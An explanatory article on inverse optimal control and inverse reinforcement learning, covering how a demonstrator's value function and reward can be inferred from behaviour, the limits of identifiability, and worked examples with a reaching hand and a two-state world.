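# Inverse optimal control: recovering a demonstrator's value function, and when the recovered policy is optimal

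## What does inverse optimal control infer?

Inverse optimal control infers a goal from behaviour by looking for a cost that the behaviour minimises. Ordinary optimal control does the reverse, starting with a goal expressed as a cost and finding the behaviour that minimises it. Machine-learning researchers study almost the same problem as inverse optimal control under the name inverse reinforcement learning. They use rewards where control engineers use costs, which makes little difference because a reward is a cost with its sign reversed.

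The demonstrator is the person, animal or existing machine whose behaviour supplies the data. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of workers choosing between job offers, shoppers redeeming coupons, physicians deciding on treatments and pilots flying helicopters. In each example, the data include situations and actions but not the reward.

### A hand moving to a cup

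Suppose a person reaches for a cup. The state is the information about the hand at a given moment that is needed to predict its motion, here its position and velocity. The action is the muscle force, which the person controls. The dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the present state and action. The cost is a number added at each moment for distance from the cup and for effort. A policy is a rule that gives the action in each state, including states the hand never passes through on this reach. The value function gives the total cost still to come from each state if the person acts optimally from there on. It is low near the cup and high far away.

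A simplified version of the problem can be solved by hand. It is only an illustration, not a finding about how people reach. Let x be the hand's position along a line, with the cup at zero. Ignore momentum, so the person controls the velocity u directly, and suppose the person minimises the integral of 2x² + ½u² over time. The optimal policy is then u = −2x. Ten centimetres from the cup, the hand moves towards it at twenty centimetres per second, and it slows as it gets closer. The demonstrator's value function, marked with a star, is V*(x) = x².

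### Two settings

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning models the demonstrator with a Markov decision process, in which time moves in steps and chance may play a part. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular model by far. It has a set of states s and a set of actions a, both finite here. The transition probability p(s′|s,a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward r(s,a) is the payoff of that step, and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes a payoff one step later worth γ times as much. The value function satisfies the Bellman equation:

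V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action can lead to. The quantity in brackets is written Q*(s,a), and the optimal policy picks the action that maximizes it. The equation has exactly one solution. Rawat and Rust (2026) give the standard reason in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Applying the right-hand side to two different guesses for V* shrinks the distance between them to at most γ times what it was, so repeating this leads to the same function from any starting guess.

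The reaching hand fits this setting if we divide the line into cells. At each step, the hand can move one cell either way or stay put, and it receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the cup. With γ = 0.9, the values are 0 at the cup, −1 one cell away, −1.9 two cells away and −2.71 three cells away.

Engineers more often work in continuous time, with a control-affine system:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

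Here x is the list of state variables, ẋ is its rate of change, and u is the list of controls. The function f(x) is the drift, the motion that would occur without control, and g(x) is a matrix of how strongly each control affects each state variable. The drift can be arbitrarily nonlinear, and only the control has to enter linearly, as motor torque does in a robot arm.

The cost per unit of time is l(x) + ½uᵀRu. The function l(x) is the price of being in state x, zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The matrix R is the price of effort; it is symmetric and makes every nonzero control cost something. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that uᵀRu is a single number, a weighted sum of squares in the simplest case. Adding up this cost over all future time under the optimal policy gives V*(x). If V* is smooth, it satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, the continuous-time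 counterpart of Bellman's:

0 = minᵤ [ l(x) + ½uᵀRu + ∇V*(x)ᵀ(f(x) + g(x)u) ]

The gradient ∇V*(x) points in the direction in which the value function rises fastest, and its length is the steepness of that rise. The last term is therefore the rate at which V* changes as the system moves. Under the optimal policy, the remaining cost falls exactly as fast as the person incurs it. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) make the same point for linear systems in discrete time. They conclude that the optimal value function is also a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose steady decrease proves that the system is stable.

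The minimum is easy to find because the bracket is quadratic in u. Setting its derivative to zero gives Ru + g(x)ᵀ∇V*(x) = 0, and so the optimal policy is

u = −R⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇V*(x)

This amounts to moving downhill on the value function, in the directions the controls can push, and more gently where effort is expensive. Putting the policy back into the equation and solving for the state cost gives

l(x) = ½∇V*(x)ᵀg(x)R⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇V*(x) − ∇V*(x)ᵀf(x)

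For the hand, f = 0, g = 1 and R = 1, so the last formula becomes 2x² = ½(dV*/dx)², and the slope dV*/dx is either 2x or −2x. The slope must be 2x because the running cost is never negative, so the total cost V* cannot be negative either. This gives V* = x² and u = −2x.

### The problem turned round

| | Forward problem | Inverse problem |
|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process | Given p, γ and the reward r, find V* and the optimal policy | Given p, γ and the demonstrator's policy or a log of its actions, find r |
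| Control-affine system | Given f, g, R and the state cost l, find V* and the optimal policy | Given f, g, R and the demonstrator's controls, find V* or l |

In the classical inverse problem, as Arora and Doshi describe it, the learner can see the full state, knows the possible actions and the transition probabilities, and assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. Researchers also relax these conditions. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (2026), for example, concerns linear systems with quadratic costs whose dynamics the learner does not know.

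For a single control with a constant weight, fixing R in advance only sets the unit of cost. If the cost of the reach is ½qx² + ½ρu², the optimal policy is u = −√(q/ρ)x, so watching the hand reveals only the ratio q/ρ, and we can set ρ = 1. With two or more controls, R also determines how heavily one is penalized relative to another (shoulder against wrist, say), which is a real assumption about the demonstrator. Fixing the discount factor is too, because someone who passes up a large later payoff may be impatient or may not want it.

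### Origins

The question first came up in control theory. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy and the problem's constraints, looked for the criteria that lead to that policy, and solved some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the question in its classic form, which is to find all the performance indices (total costs) for which a given control law (policy) is optimal. He considered only linear systems with one control and quadratic costs, and found an exact test for whether a given stable law is optimal for at least one such cost. The test uses the system's response at each frequency.

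Engineers soon asked the same question about people. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, noted that designers often tried one cost function after another until the resulting controller looked good. This made the choice of cost function arbitrary, so they suggested that it might be better to start with the controller and ask what it optimises. They applied this approach to published mathematical models of human operators at manual controls. The results were inconclusive. Some models did not fit the theory, though some trends were consistent with an operator who optimises. They also warned that if any cost function is allowed, every control system is optimal for some cost function, even an unstable system, so the inference is meaningful only if the allowed cost functions are restricted first.

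Casti (1980) went beyond the linear case in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory* and gave conditions under which two cost functions lead to the same policy when the dynamics are fixed.

Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 1998 as inverse reinforcement learning. According to Arora and Doshi, one use he had in mind was modelling human and animal behaviour, where nobody can write the reward down by hand. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterises the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal, which is usually large. It also offers three algorithms, two for a policy known in full and one for a policy known only from recorded trajectories. Economists had separately developed dynamic discrete choice, which estimates people's preferences from their decisions over time, and Rawat and Rust's survey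 shows how close its mathematics is to that of inverse reinforcement learning.

### What counts as success

"Recovering the goal" can mean four different things, and a method can manage one and fail at another.

The most modest target is the demonstrator's policy, which gives the action the demonstrator takes in each state. A second target is the value function V*, whose estimate is written V̂ ("V-hat"). In a control-affine system with known f, g and R, the two formulas above give both the policy and the state cost from the value function. A third target is the reward or cost function itself, which scores each step separately from the dynamics. The last is a policy that only has to perform as well as the demonstrator's. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm for this last target. The algorithm comes close to the demonstrator's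 performance, measured by the demonstrator's unknown reward, though it may never find that reward.

Researchers use the term "inverse optimal control" differently. Arora and Doshi write that it learns a map from states to actions, and that only inverse reinforcement learning recovers the reward. This is hard to reconcile with Kalman's statement of the problem, in which the map is given and the cost must be found.

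There are also four errors to measure, and they do not line up neatly with the targets:

- Misfit on the data compares the learned policy with the demonstrator's actions in the recorded states only. It may be the share of actions that disagree or, for continuous controls, the average squared difference.
- The difference between policies makes the same comparison over all states, or over some chosen distribution of them.
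- The difference between value functions is the distance between V* and V̂, for instance the largest gap at any state.
- The optimality gap is the extra cost, under the demonstrator's true cost, of following the learned policy instead of the demonstrator's optimal one. From state x it equals J(x) − V*(x), where J(x) is the true total cost of starting at x and following the learned policy.

The difference between value functions is easy to confuse with the optimality gap. V̂ is the learner's estimate of future cost, while J is the actual cost of the learned policy. Arora and Doshi recommend a measure they call inverse learning error, which is the same as the optimality gap because it evaluates both policies under the true reward.

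In the hand example, a large error in the value function can produce a small optimality gap, or none. Suppose a learner infers V̂ = 1.5x², which gives the policy u = −3x. Both the value function and the hand's speed are 50% too high. Under the true cost function, this policy has a total cost of about 1.083x², compared with the optimal x², so the optimality gap is only 8%. A learner that infers V̂ = x² + 5 has the wrong value at every x but no optimality gap, because the policy depends only on the slope of V̂, which the added constant doesn't change.

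A policy can also fit the data perfectly and still be far from optimal. In the version with cells, take a learned policy that moves correctly from every cell except the one next to the cup, where it stays put. The hand never reaches the cup, so the penalties continue forever and the value from that cell is −10 instead of −1. If the recordings stop before that cell, the misfit on the data is exactly zero. Arora and Doshi object to counting disagreements between policies for essentially this reason, since the one state where the policies differ may determine whether the task succeeds. Computing the optimality gap, however, requires the true reward. Researchers can compute the gap in theorems and in tests where they wrote the reward themselves, but with a real demonstrator they can at best bound it.

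### Why not simply copy the actions?

Imitation learning, or behavioural cloning, only fits a rule to pairs of states and actions. It doesn't need to assume that the demonstrator performs well. This may well be enough for a learner who will face the same task under the same conditions.

Arora and Doshi, following Russell, argue for inferring the goal because a reward carries over to a new environment better than a policy does. Even a small change in the dynamics can spoil a policy, while what the demonstrator wants stays the same. For example, suppose an elastic band pulls the hand away from the cup at a speed equal to the distance between them, so that ẋ = x + u. The copied policy u = −2x still reaches the cup, but at a total cost of 2x². Solving the new problem with the original cost function gives u = −3.24x and a cost of 1.62x². If the band is twice as strong, the copied policy exactly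 cancels the pull and the hand doesn't move.

The old value function does not help here, because substituting V* = x² into the policy formula gives u = −2x again. The band changed only the drift f, which does not appear in that formula. The cost transfers to the new dynamics, but V* does not because it depends on the old ones, and the learner can recover the cost from V* only by using those old dynamics.

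Economists want to infer preferences for much the same reason. Rawat and Rust cite a study of the Danish car market, where taxes on new cars had long been among the highest in the world and had hardly varied, so past behaviour alone could not show what a lower tax would do. A model of car buyers' preferences predicted that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut emissions. The prediction is only as good as the inferred preferences, which depend heavily on the assumption that buyers choose optimally.

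### Two meanings of noise

"Noise" in a demonstration can mean two things. The demonstrator's actions may deviate from the optimal ones, as when a hand shakes, or the actions may be optimal but recorded inaccurately, as when a camera misplaces the hand by a centimetre. An error in the action changes the next state, to which the demonstrator then responds, while a recording error affects only the data. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) deals with the second kind, noisy observations.

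Actions that look random need not be mistakes. In a Markov decision process, one action is nearly always strictly best, so an optimal demonstrator would choose the same action every time it returned to a state, yet people's choices vary. Economists explain this variation by assuming that each action carries a small bonus that changes from moment to moment and that only the person can see. Many machine-learning researchers assume instead that the demonstrator is rewarded for entropy, meaning for keeping its choices spread out. Both assumptions lead to a soft-optimal policy, which takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a), where Q now includes the expected future bonuses. Better actions are exponentially more likely, but every action remains possible. Kang proves that if the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, and the scales match,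 the two explanations give identical probabilities for everything in the log, so no amount of such data can tell them apart.

In strictly noiseless demonstrations, the demonstrator's actions are exactly optimal and are recorded exactly. The dynamics can still be random. If someone jogs the demonstrator's elbow, the hand lands in a new state, and the demonstrator's next action is the optimal one for that state.

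## Which rewards explain the same behaviour?

Suppose a learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly in every state from noiseless demonstrations, and also knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Many different rewards will still fit the policy. These form the feasible reward set, and more demonstrations in the same setting can't shrink it, because they would only show the policy the learner already knows. Identifiability is the question of whether this knowledge determines the reward and, if not, how the reward could change and still fit the policy.

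Which rewards explain the same behaviour depends heavily on how the demonstrator chooses actions. A demonstrator who always takes the best action reveals much less about its reward than a soft-optimal one, who sometimes takes worse actions.

### A demonstrator who always takes the best action

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* contains the basic result for this case, which is simplest when the reward R(s) depends only on the state. R is then a column of numbers, one for each state. For each action a, Pₐ is the matrix whose row for state s lists the probabilities of the next state after action a. We relabel the actions, state by state if necessary, so that the demonstrator always takes a₁.

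Someone who follows this policy forever collects R now and the discounted value of the next state afterwards, so V = R + γPₐ₁V. Solving for V gives

V = (I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below 1.

The policy is optimal exactly when no one-step deviation pays. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turns this into a comparison of next states. The demonstrator collects R(s) whichever action it takes, so R(s) drops out, and what remains is Pₐ₁V ≥ PₐV for every other action a. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

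(Pₐ₁ − Pₐ)(I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a₁

The inequality has to hold in every row, which means in every state.

Zero reward always satisfies the condition, because it makes the left-hand side zero. So does any reward that assigns the same amount c to every state, since every state then has the value c/(1 − γ) and no action leads to a better state than any other. Amin and Singh (2016) add, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that a constant reward remains consistent with any number of further observations in other environments. A demonstrator with a constant reward is indifferent between all policies, so it might follow whichever one the learner sees.

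A world has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move, which always succeed. The discount factor is 0.9, and the demonstrator always moves from A and stays in B. Then V(B) = 10R(B) and V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B). The demonstrator's action is optimal in each state exactly when V(B) ≥ V(A), which simplifies to R(B) ≥ R(A). The learner can infer that B's reward is at least as large as A's, but not the size of the difference.

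A deterministic policy shows which action is best in each state but not by how much, so it constrains the reward only through inequalities. Small changes to the reward usually leave the best actions unchanged, so the feasible set is typically a full-dimensional region of reward space.

If the reward may also depend on the action, even more rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of 1 for the observed action in each state and 0 for any other action makes any deterministic policy optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions a version in which the reward for the observed action can be any positive amount in each state. This version can fail when the amounts differ. If moving from A to B earns 100 and staying in B earns 1, the best plan in B is to return to A and collect the 100 again.

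### A soft-optimal demonstrator

Cao and colleagues' main results concern a soft-optimal demonstrator, who collects λ times the entropy of its choices on top of the reward. The number λ is the temperature, and as it approaches zero the demonstrator goes back to always taking the best action. Write π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s. Three equations describe the optimum:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

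V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

The equation for V is a smoothed version of the maximum in Bellman's equation. Taking the logarithm of the equation for π and substituting the formula for Q gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The learner knows the first term on the right, because it knows the policy, but it doesn't know V. Cao and colleagues prove that any function v of the state can take V's place. Each v gives exactly one reward,

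r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where E averages over the possible next states. Every reward that leads to the observed policy has this form.

We can check that this works by adding γE[v(s′)] to both sides. The right-hand side becomes λ log π(a|s) + v(s), which is Q(s,a) if v is the value function. Substituting this into the equation for V gives v(s) + λ log Σₐ π(a|s). The probabilities sum to one, so the logarithm is zero and the result is v(s), as required.

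No other function solves the equation for the same reward, for the same reason that Bellman's equation has only one solution.

Choosing v therefore means choosing the demonstrator's value function. The policy alone gives no information about this function, since for any value function, some reward yields both that function and the observed policy. Recovering V* requires another source of information.

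Cao and colleagues also reach this result by counting. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n free numbers, one value of v for each state. If the demonstrator always takes the best action, the feasible set usually has all nk dimensions. Occasional worse actions are informative because their frequency shows how much worse they are. If a demonstrator chooses one action four times as often as another, the two actions' Q-values differ by λ log 4.

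### Potential shaping

Any two rewards in the soft-optimal feasible set differ by w(s) − γE[w(s′)] for some function w of the state. Adding such a term to a reward is called potential shaping. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it as adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward that may depend on the next state, s′. The potential Φ equals −w here.

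Suppose w is 10 in state B and 0 elsewhere, and γ = 0.9. Potential shaping then lowers the reward for entering B by 9 and raises the reward one step later by 10, which is worth 9 after discounting. If the demonstrator stays in B for another step, that step's reward rises by 10 and falls by 9, and the 9 is offset in the same way one step later. Along any path, these changes cancel except for w at the starting state, which the demonstrator's actions can't affect. As Skalse and colleagues recount, Ng and co-authors proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every Markov decision process.

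For a demonstrator who always takes the best action, potential shaping gives only some of the rewards that explain the behaviour. Skalse and colleagues describe all of them. A reward r has the same optimal actions if and only if there is a function Ψ of the state such that r(s,a) + γE[Ψ(s′)] equals Ψ(s) for every optimal action and is less than Ψ(s) for every other action. Such rewards exist for any choice of Ψ, which is then their optimal value function.

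Skalse and colleagues assume that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time, so the learner can conclude that an action it never sees is strictly worse. This normally rules out zero reward, which makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell's condition allows ties, so zero reward satisfies it.

### Two states, four rewards

In another version of the example with states A and B, the demonstrator is soft-optimal with temperature 1. It moves from A with probability 0.8 and stays in B with probability 0.8. If the learner sets v to zero in both states, the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability, which is −0.22 for the two likely actions (probability 0.8) and −1.61 for the two unlikely ones (probability 0.2).

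Now let the learner set v(B) = 10 and leave v(A) at zero. The formula gives

- moving from A: −0.22 + 0 − 9 = −9.22
- staying in A: −1.61 + 0 − 0 = −1.61
- staying in B: −0.22 + 10 − 9 = 0.78
- moving from B: −1.61 + 10 − 0 = 8.39

On this account the demonstrator strongly dislikes moving to B and, once there, would strongly like to leave. Yet its policy is the same as before. In A, moving has a Q-value of −9.22 + 9 = −0.22, against −1.61 for staying, the same comparison as with v = 0. In B, staying has a Q-value of 9.78 and moving has 8.39, so the gap is again 1.39, the logarithm of 4.

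The table adds two more reward functions from the same feasible set. One gives both actions the same reward in each state, and the other gives zero reward for staying.

| v(A), v(B) | Move from A | Stay in A | Stay in B | Move from B | Chance of moving from A, γ = 0.9 | Chance of moving from A, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 80% | 80% |
| 0, 10 | −9.22 | −1.61 | 0.78 | 8.39 | 80% | 0.05% |
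| 0, 1.54 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.07 | −0.07 | 80% | 50% |
| 16.09, 2.23 | 13.86 | 0 | 0 | −13.86 | 80% | over 99.9% |

The last column shows how the demonstrator behaves if the discount factor drops to zero, so that it cares only about the immediate reward. It stays in A over 99.9% of the time with v(B) = 10, but behaves as before with v = 0. All four rewards fit the original behaviour perfectly, so if a learner picked one arbitrarily, its predictions could vary widely depending on which one it picked.

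### Two discount factors or two environments

The learner can use the same change of discount factor to tell the four rewards apart. Suppose it can also watch a demonstrator with the same reward and a discount factor of zero. In state A, this zero-discount demonstrator's log-odds of moving rather than staying are r(A, move) − r(A, stay). With a discount factor of 0.9, the log-odds are that difference plus 0.9 × (v(B) − v(A)). Subtracting the zero-discount log-odds from these and dividing by 0.9 gives v(B) − v(A). If the zero-discount demonstrator still moves 80% of the time, v(B) − v(A) is zero. If it almost always stays, with log-odds of −7.61, v(B) − v(A) is (1.39 + 7.61)/0.9 = 10.

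Only a constant remains undetermined. Adding 10 to v in both states adds 1 to every reward and doesn't change anyone's behaviour. The observations in B give a second equation for the same difference, so the learner can also check whether a single reward fits both policies.

Cao and colleagues prove this in general for two soft-optimal demonstrators who share a reward but have different discount factors or face different transition probabilities. Write γ and E for one demonstrator's discount factor and average over next states, and γ̃ and Ẽ for the other's. Their condition, which they call value-distinguishing, is that whenever two functions w and w̃ satisfy

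w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state and action

at least one of them is constant. If it holds, the learner can recover the reward up to a constant, provided that any reward fits both policies.

That condition is hard to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent one that a computer can test. For each action a, the test places the matrices I − γ₁Pₐ¹ and I − γ₂Pₐ² side by side, where the superscripts mark the two environments, and then stacks the results for all the actions. With n states, the learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. There are 2n unknown values, n for each demonstrator, and the required rank is one less because the constant cannot be recovered. With three demonstrators, a larger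 matrix built in the same way must have rank 3n − 1.

The test is simpler if the two demonstrators face the same environment and differ only in their discount factors. The differences Pₐ₁ − Pₐ for all the other actions a, stacked into one matrix, must have rank n − 1. This means that only constant functions of the state have the same average next value for every action. For A and B, the difference between staying and moving is a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its rank is 1, so the example passes.

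The condition often held in Rolland and colleagues' experiments. They generated random environments with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was 35, as the theorem requires, in all 100 trials. The condition also held in a 100-cell grid where a step went to a random neighbouring cell 40% of the time for one demonstrator and 20% of the time for the other.

Suitable demonstrators are hard to find in practice, because the two must share a reward and the learner must know both discount factors. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, treat the discount factor as known because inferring it from choices requires further assumptions or information. Changing the environment seems more realistic. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one demonstrator adapt as its environment changes over time, which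 happens constantly in economics and finance.

Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes a variable that evolves independently of the actions and the other variables, the learner can't recover the reward, even up to a constant, however many demonstrators it observes. For example, a farmer may enjoy sunshine for its own sake, but the farmer can't change the weather, so this preference never affects a decision.

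An optimal policy for a new environment can sometimes be found without recovering the reward. Rolland and colleagues work out when every reward that fits two demonstrators will give an optimal policy in a third environment. The condition, again one of rank, is that adding a demonstrator from the third environment must not narrow the reward any further. They tested it on a grid of 100 cells with four wind directions, where the wind blows the demonstrator an extra step. After observing four demonstrators under different wind patterns, they could compute the optimal policy for a new pattern without recovering the reward. If only the discount factor changes, two demonstrators with different discount factors are enough, provided that one action gives the same distribution of next states whether it comes before or after any other action. In the two-state world, staying is such an action.

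### Choosing the tasks

Amin and Singh let the learner design the environments. Their demonstrator always takes an optimal action, and its reward depends only on the state. They distinguish two reasons why a learner may fail to identify the reward. The first is that multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every environment. The second is that the demonstrator's behaviour in the environments seen so far doesn't reveal enough about the reward, a problem that a better choice of environments can eliminate.

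When the learner can set the transition probabilities freely, the procedure has two stages. The first is a knockout tournament to find the best and worst states. The learner pairs up the states, and the demonstrator chooses which state in each pair to stay in. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates. In the second stage, the demonstrator starts in each of the other states and chooses between staying there forever and taking a gamble that leads permanently to either the best or the worst state. The learner adjusts the odds until the gamble is exactly as good as staying. If that gamble has a 0.7 chance of leading to the best state, the original state's reward is 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

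The number of environments grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about twenty environments are needed. The reward's scale and any constant added to it remain unknown. The procedure also assumes that the true reward isn't constant, because a demonstrator with a constant reward might do anything.

Amin and Singh thought it unrealistic for a learner to arrange the world so freely, so they also studied one who can only put up walls in a maze. Suppose the demonstrator always walks to square x by a shortest route. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y, which it passes on the way. New walls can put x 11 steps away and y only 4, and the demonstrator's choice then shows how it weighs one against the other. In their tests on a 10-by-10 grid, one square had reward 10, five had reward 1 and the rest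 had 0. They tried 100 mazes, one at a time, with ten settings of a standard selection method. Even the best combination had an error above 5 on its worst square, which is more than half the largest reward.

### Assuming more about the reward

Where a learner can't vary the environment, it can restrict the rewards it is willing to consider.

**Rewards that depend only on the state.** Cao and colleagues show that one soft-optimal demonstrator can then be enough. Such a reward exists only if some function v satisfies

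λ [log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s)] = γ (Eₐ[v(s′)] − Eₐ₀[v(s′)])

for every state s and action a, where a₀ is any fixed action and Eₐ averages over the next states after action a. If a solution exists, it determines the reward up to a constant under exactly the condition given earlier for two discount factors in the same environment: only constant functions may have the same average next value under every action.

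In the two-state world, the demonstrator's choices in A require v(B) − v(A) = 1.39/0.9 = 1.54. Its choices in B require the same difference, so a state-only reward exists, and it is 1.54 higher per step in B than in A (third row of the table). If the demonstrator had stayed in B 70% of the time instead of 80%, the two equations would have conflicted and no state-only reward would have fitted. But a fit doesn't prove that the demonstrator's reward depends only on the state, as the other three rows show.

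For deterministic transitions, Cao and colleagues restate the uniqueness condition in terms of links between states. Two states are linked if the demonstrator can reach either in one step from the same state, and chains of links must connect all the states. The condition fails, for instance, when day and night strictly alternate whatever the demonstrator does. Adding a constant c to every daytime reward and subtracting c/γ from every night-time reward then changes no decision.

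Rolland and colleagues tested a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest. Productivity changes regardless of what the firm does, so observing two firms in different environments was not enough to determine a general reward. With 400 states, the matrix used to test this had rank 552 instead of the required 799. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: output, the capital left after depreciation, and investment. With two demonstrators, n states and d linearly independent features, the matrix for this restricted reward must have rank 2n + d. It had the required rank of 803, so the learner could recover the reward exactly, including its additive constant, because no weighted sum of these three features is constant. If a weighted sum of the features can be constant, the required rank is 2n + d − 1 and the additive constant remains unknown.

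When the reward stays the same until a known deadline, a soft-optimal demonstrator behaves differently with T steps left than with one, and Cao and colleagues use this difference to identify the reward. The learner can recover the reward up to a constant if three conditions hold. First, the learner must know the payoff at the deadline. Second, the demonstrator must be able to reach every state from the starting state in exactly T − 1 steps. Third, each sequence of actions gives a list of the expected discounted time spent in each state, and n of these lists must be linearly independent. If only the third condition fails, the learner can't recover the reward up to a constant.

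Two steps are enough in the two-state world if the demonstrator starts in A. The last step shows how the immediate rewards compare within each state. The step before it also depends on how much better it is to be in B than in A, which supplies the missing difference.

**Rewards that change rarely.** If the reward may change at every step before the deadline, the learner faces n free numbers per step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each interval for as long as one unchanging reward can explain the policy, and then starting a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. The result may still differ from the true reward, because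 the algorithm picks one of possibly several rewards that fit each interval, and the changes could have come at other times. They also look for the reward that needs the fewest features when nobody has specified the features in advance. For this they propose convex relaxations, which replace the problem with an easier one whose solution may only approximate the original's.

Economists commonly fix the reward of one action in every state, such as zero for buying nothing. Given the temperature, this uniquely determines the reward of a soft-optimal demonstrator. The last row of the table sets the reward for "stay" to zero in both states, which gives a reward of 13.86 for moving to B and −13.86 for moving back. If staying does have zero reward in both states, this is the true reward. Otherwise it is a convention that fits the data as well as any other reward in the set, and it should not be used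 to predict behaviour under a different discount factor.

Other methods choose a reward by a general principle, such as maximizing the margin by which the observed actions outperform the alternatives. This gives the learner a single reward but no further evidence about the demonstrator.

### Which ambiguities matter

A learner rarely needs the reward for its own sake. Skalse and colleagues therefore propose a test based on the reward's intended use. If all rewards that would produce the same data also produce the same result in that use, the ambiguity does not matter, and the learner can pick any of them. A later paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), applies the same test and gives the example of computing an optimal policy, for which the learned reward only has to have the same optimal policies as the true one.

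The table applies the test to perfect knowledge of the two kinds of policy, with the temperature known in the soft-optimal case.

| What the learner wants | From a soft-optimal policy | From a policy that takes only the best actions |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy in the same environment | Yes | Yes, if it includes every optimal action |
| The soft-optimal policy in the same environment | Yes | No |
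| The difference in total reward between two policies in the same environment | Yes | No |
| The value function | No | No |
| The optimal policy under new dynamics or a new discount factor | Not in general | Not in general |

The proviso about every optimal action excludes a reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal, including terrible ones. A learner that allows ties may return this reward.

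The optimality gap depends on the difference in total reward between two policies. Potential shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount from a given starting state, so it does not affect this difference. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore use the logarithm of the observed policy in place of the reward, which is the choice v = 0. This gives the correct difference between any two policies under the original dynamics and discount factor, in units of the temperature. A learner can thus measure how much worse a policy is than the demonstrator's without knowing the reward. This does not work for a demonstrator who always takes the best action, because they would behave the same way whether the difference was a cent or a million dollars.

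Two rewards that are equivalent under the original transition probabilities can lead to different policies under new ones. The formula for r(s,a) contains an average of v over next states, which the learner computes with the original probabilities. When the probabilities change, the v terms from successive steps no longer cancel.

Skalse and colleagues find a more severe problem when the reward may depend on the state where the demonstrator lands. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of +100 for the first and −100 for the second averages zero, as does a reward of zero for both, so no behaviour in that environment can show which reward the demonstrator has. If the probability of the first state rises to 60%, the averages become 20 and 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that for every state and action whose transition probabilities change, the learned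 reward's new average could be any number. This result does not apply to rewards that depend only on the state and the action, although potential shaping can still prevent those rewards from transferring correctly.

Even unlimited recordings may not show the full policy. A soft-optimal demonstrator tries every action and so eventually visits every state it can reach, which leaves the reward unconstrained only in unreachable states. A demonstrator who always takes the best action may never visit large parts of the world. The reward there can be almost anything, as long as it isn't high enough to make leaving the usual path better than staying on it.

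Skalse and colleagues also compared demonstrations with a person's judgements about which of two short stretches of behaviour is better. If the probability of choosing the better stretch rises with the difference in reward according to a logistic curve, unlimited comparisons of all possible stretches determine the reward of every transition that can occur, leaving no ambiguity from potential shaping. If the person never errs, the comparisons give only a ranking and determine less. As with the soft-optimal demonstrator, the frequency of errors shows how large the differences in reward are, and the conclusion depends on the learner having the right model of those errors.

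## Which costs make a given controller optimal?

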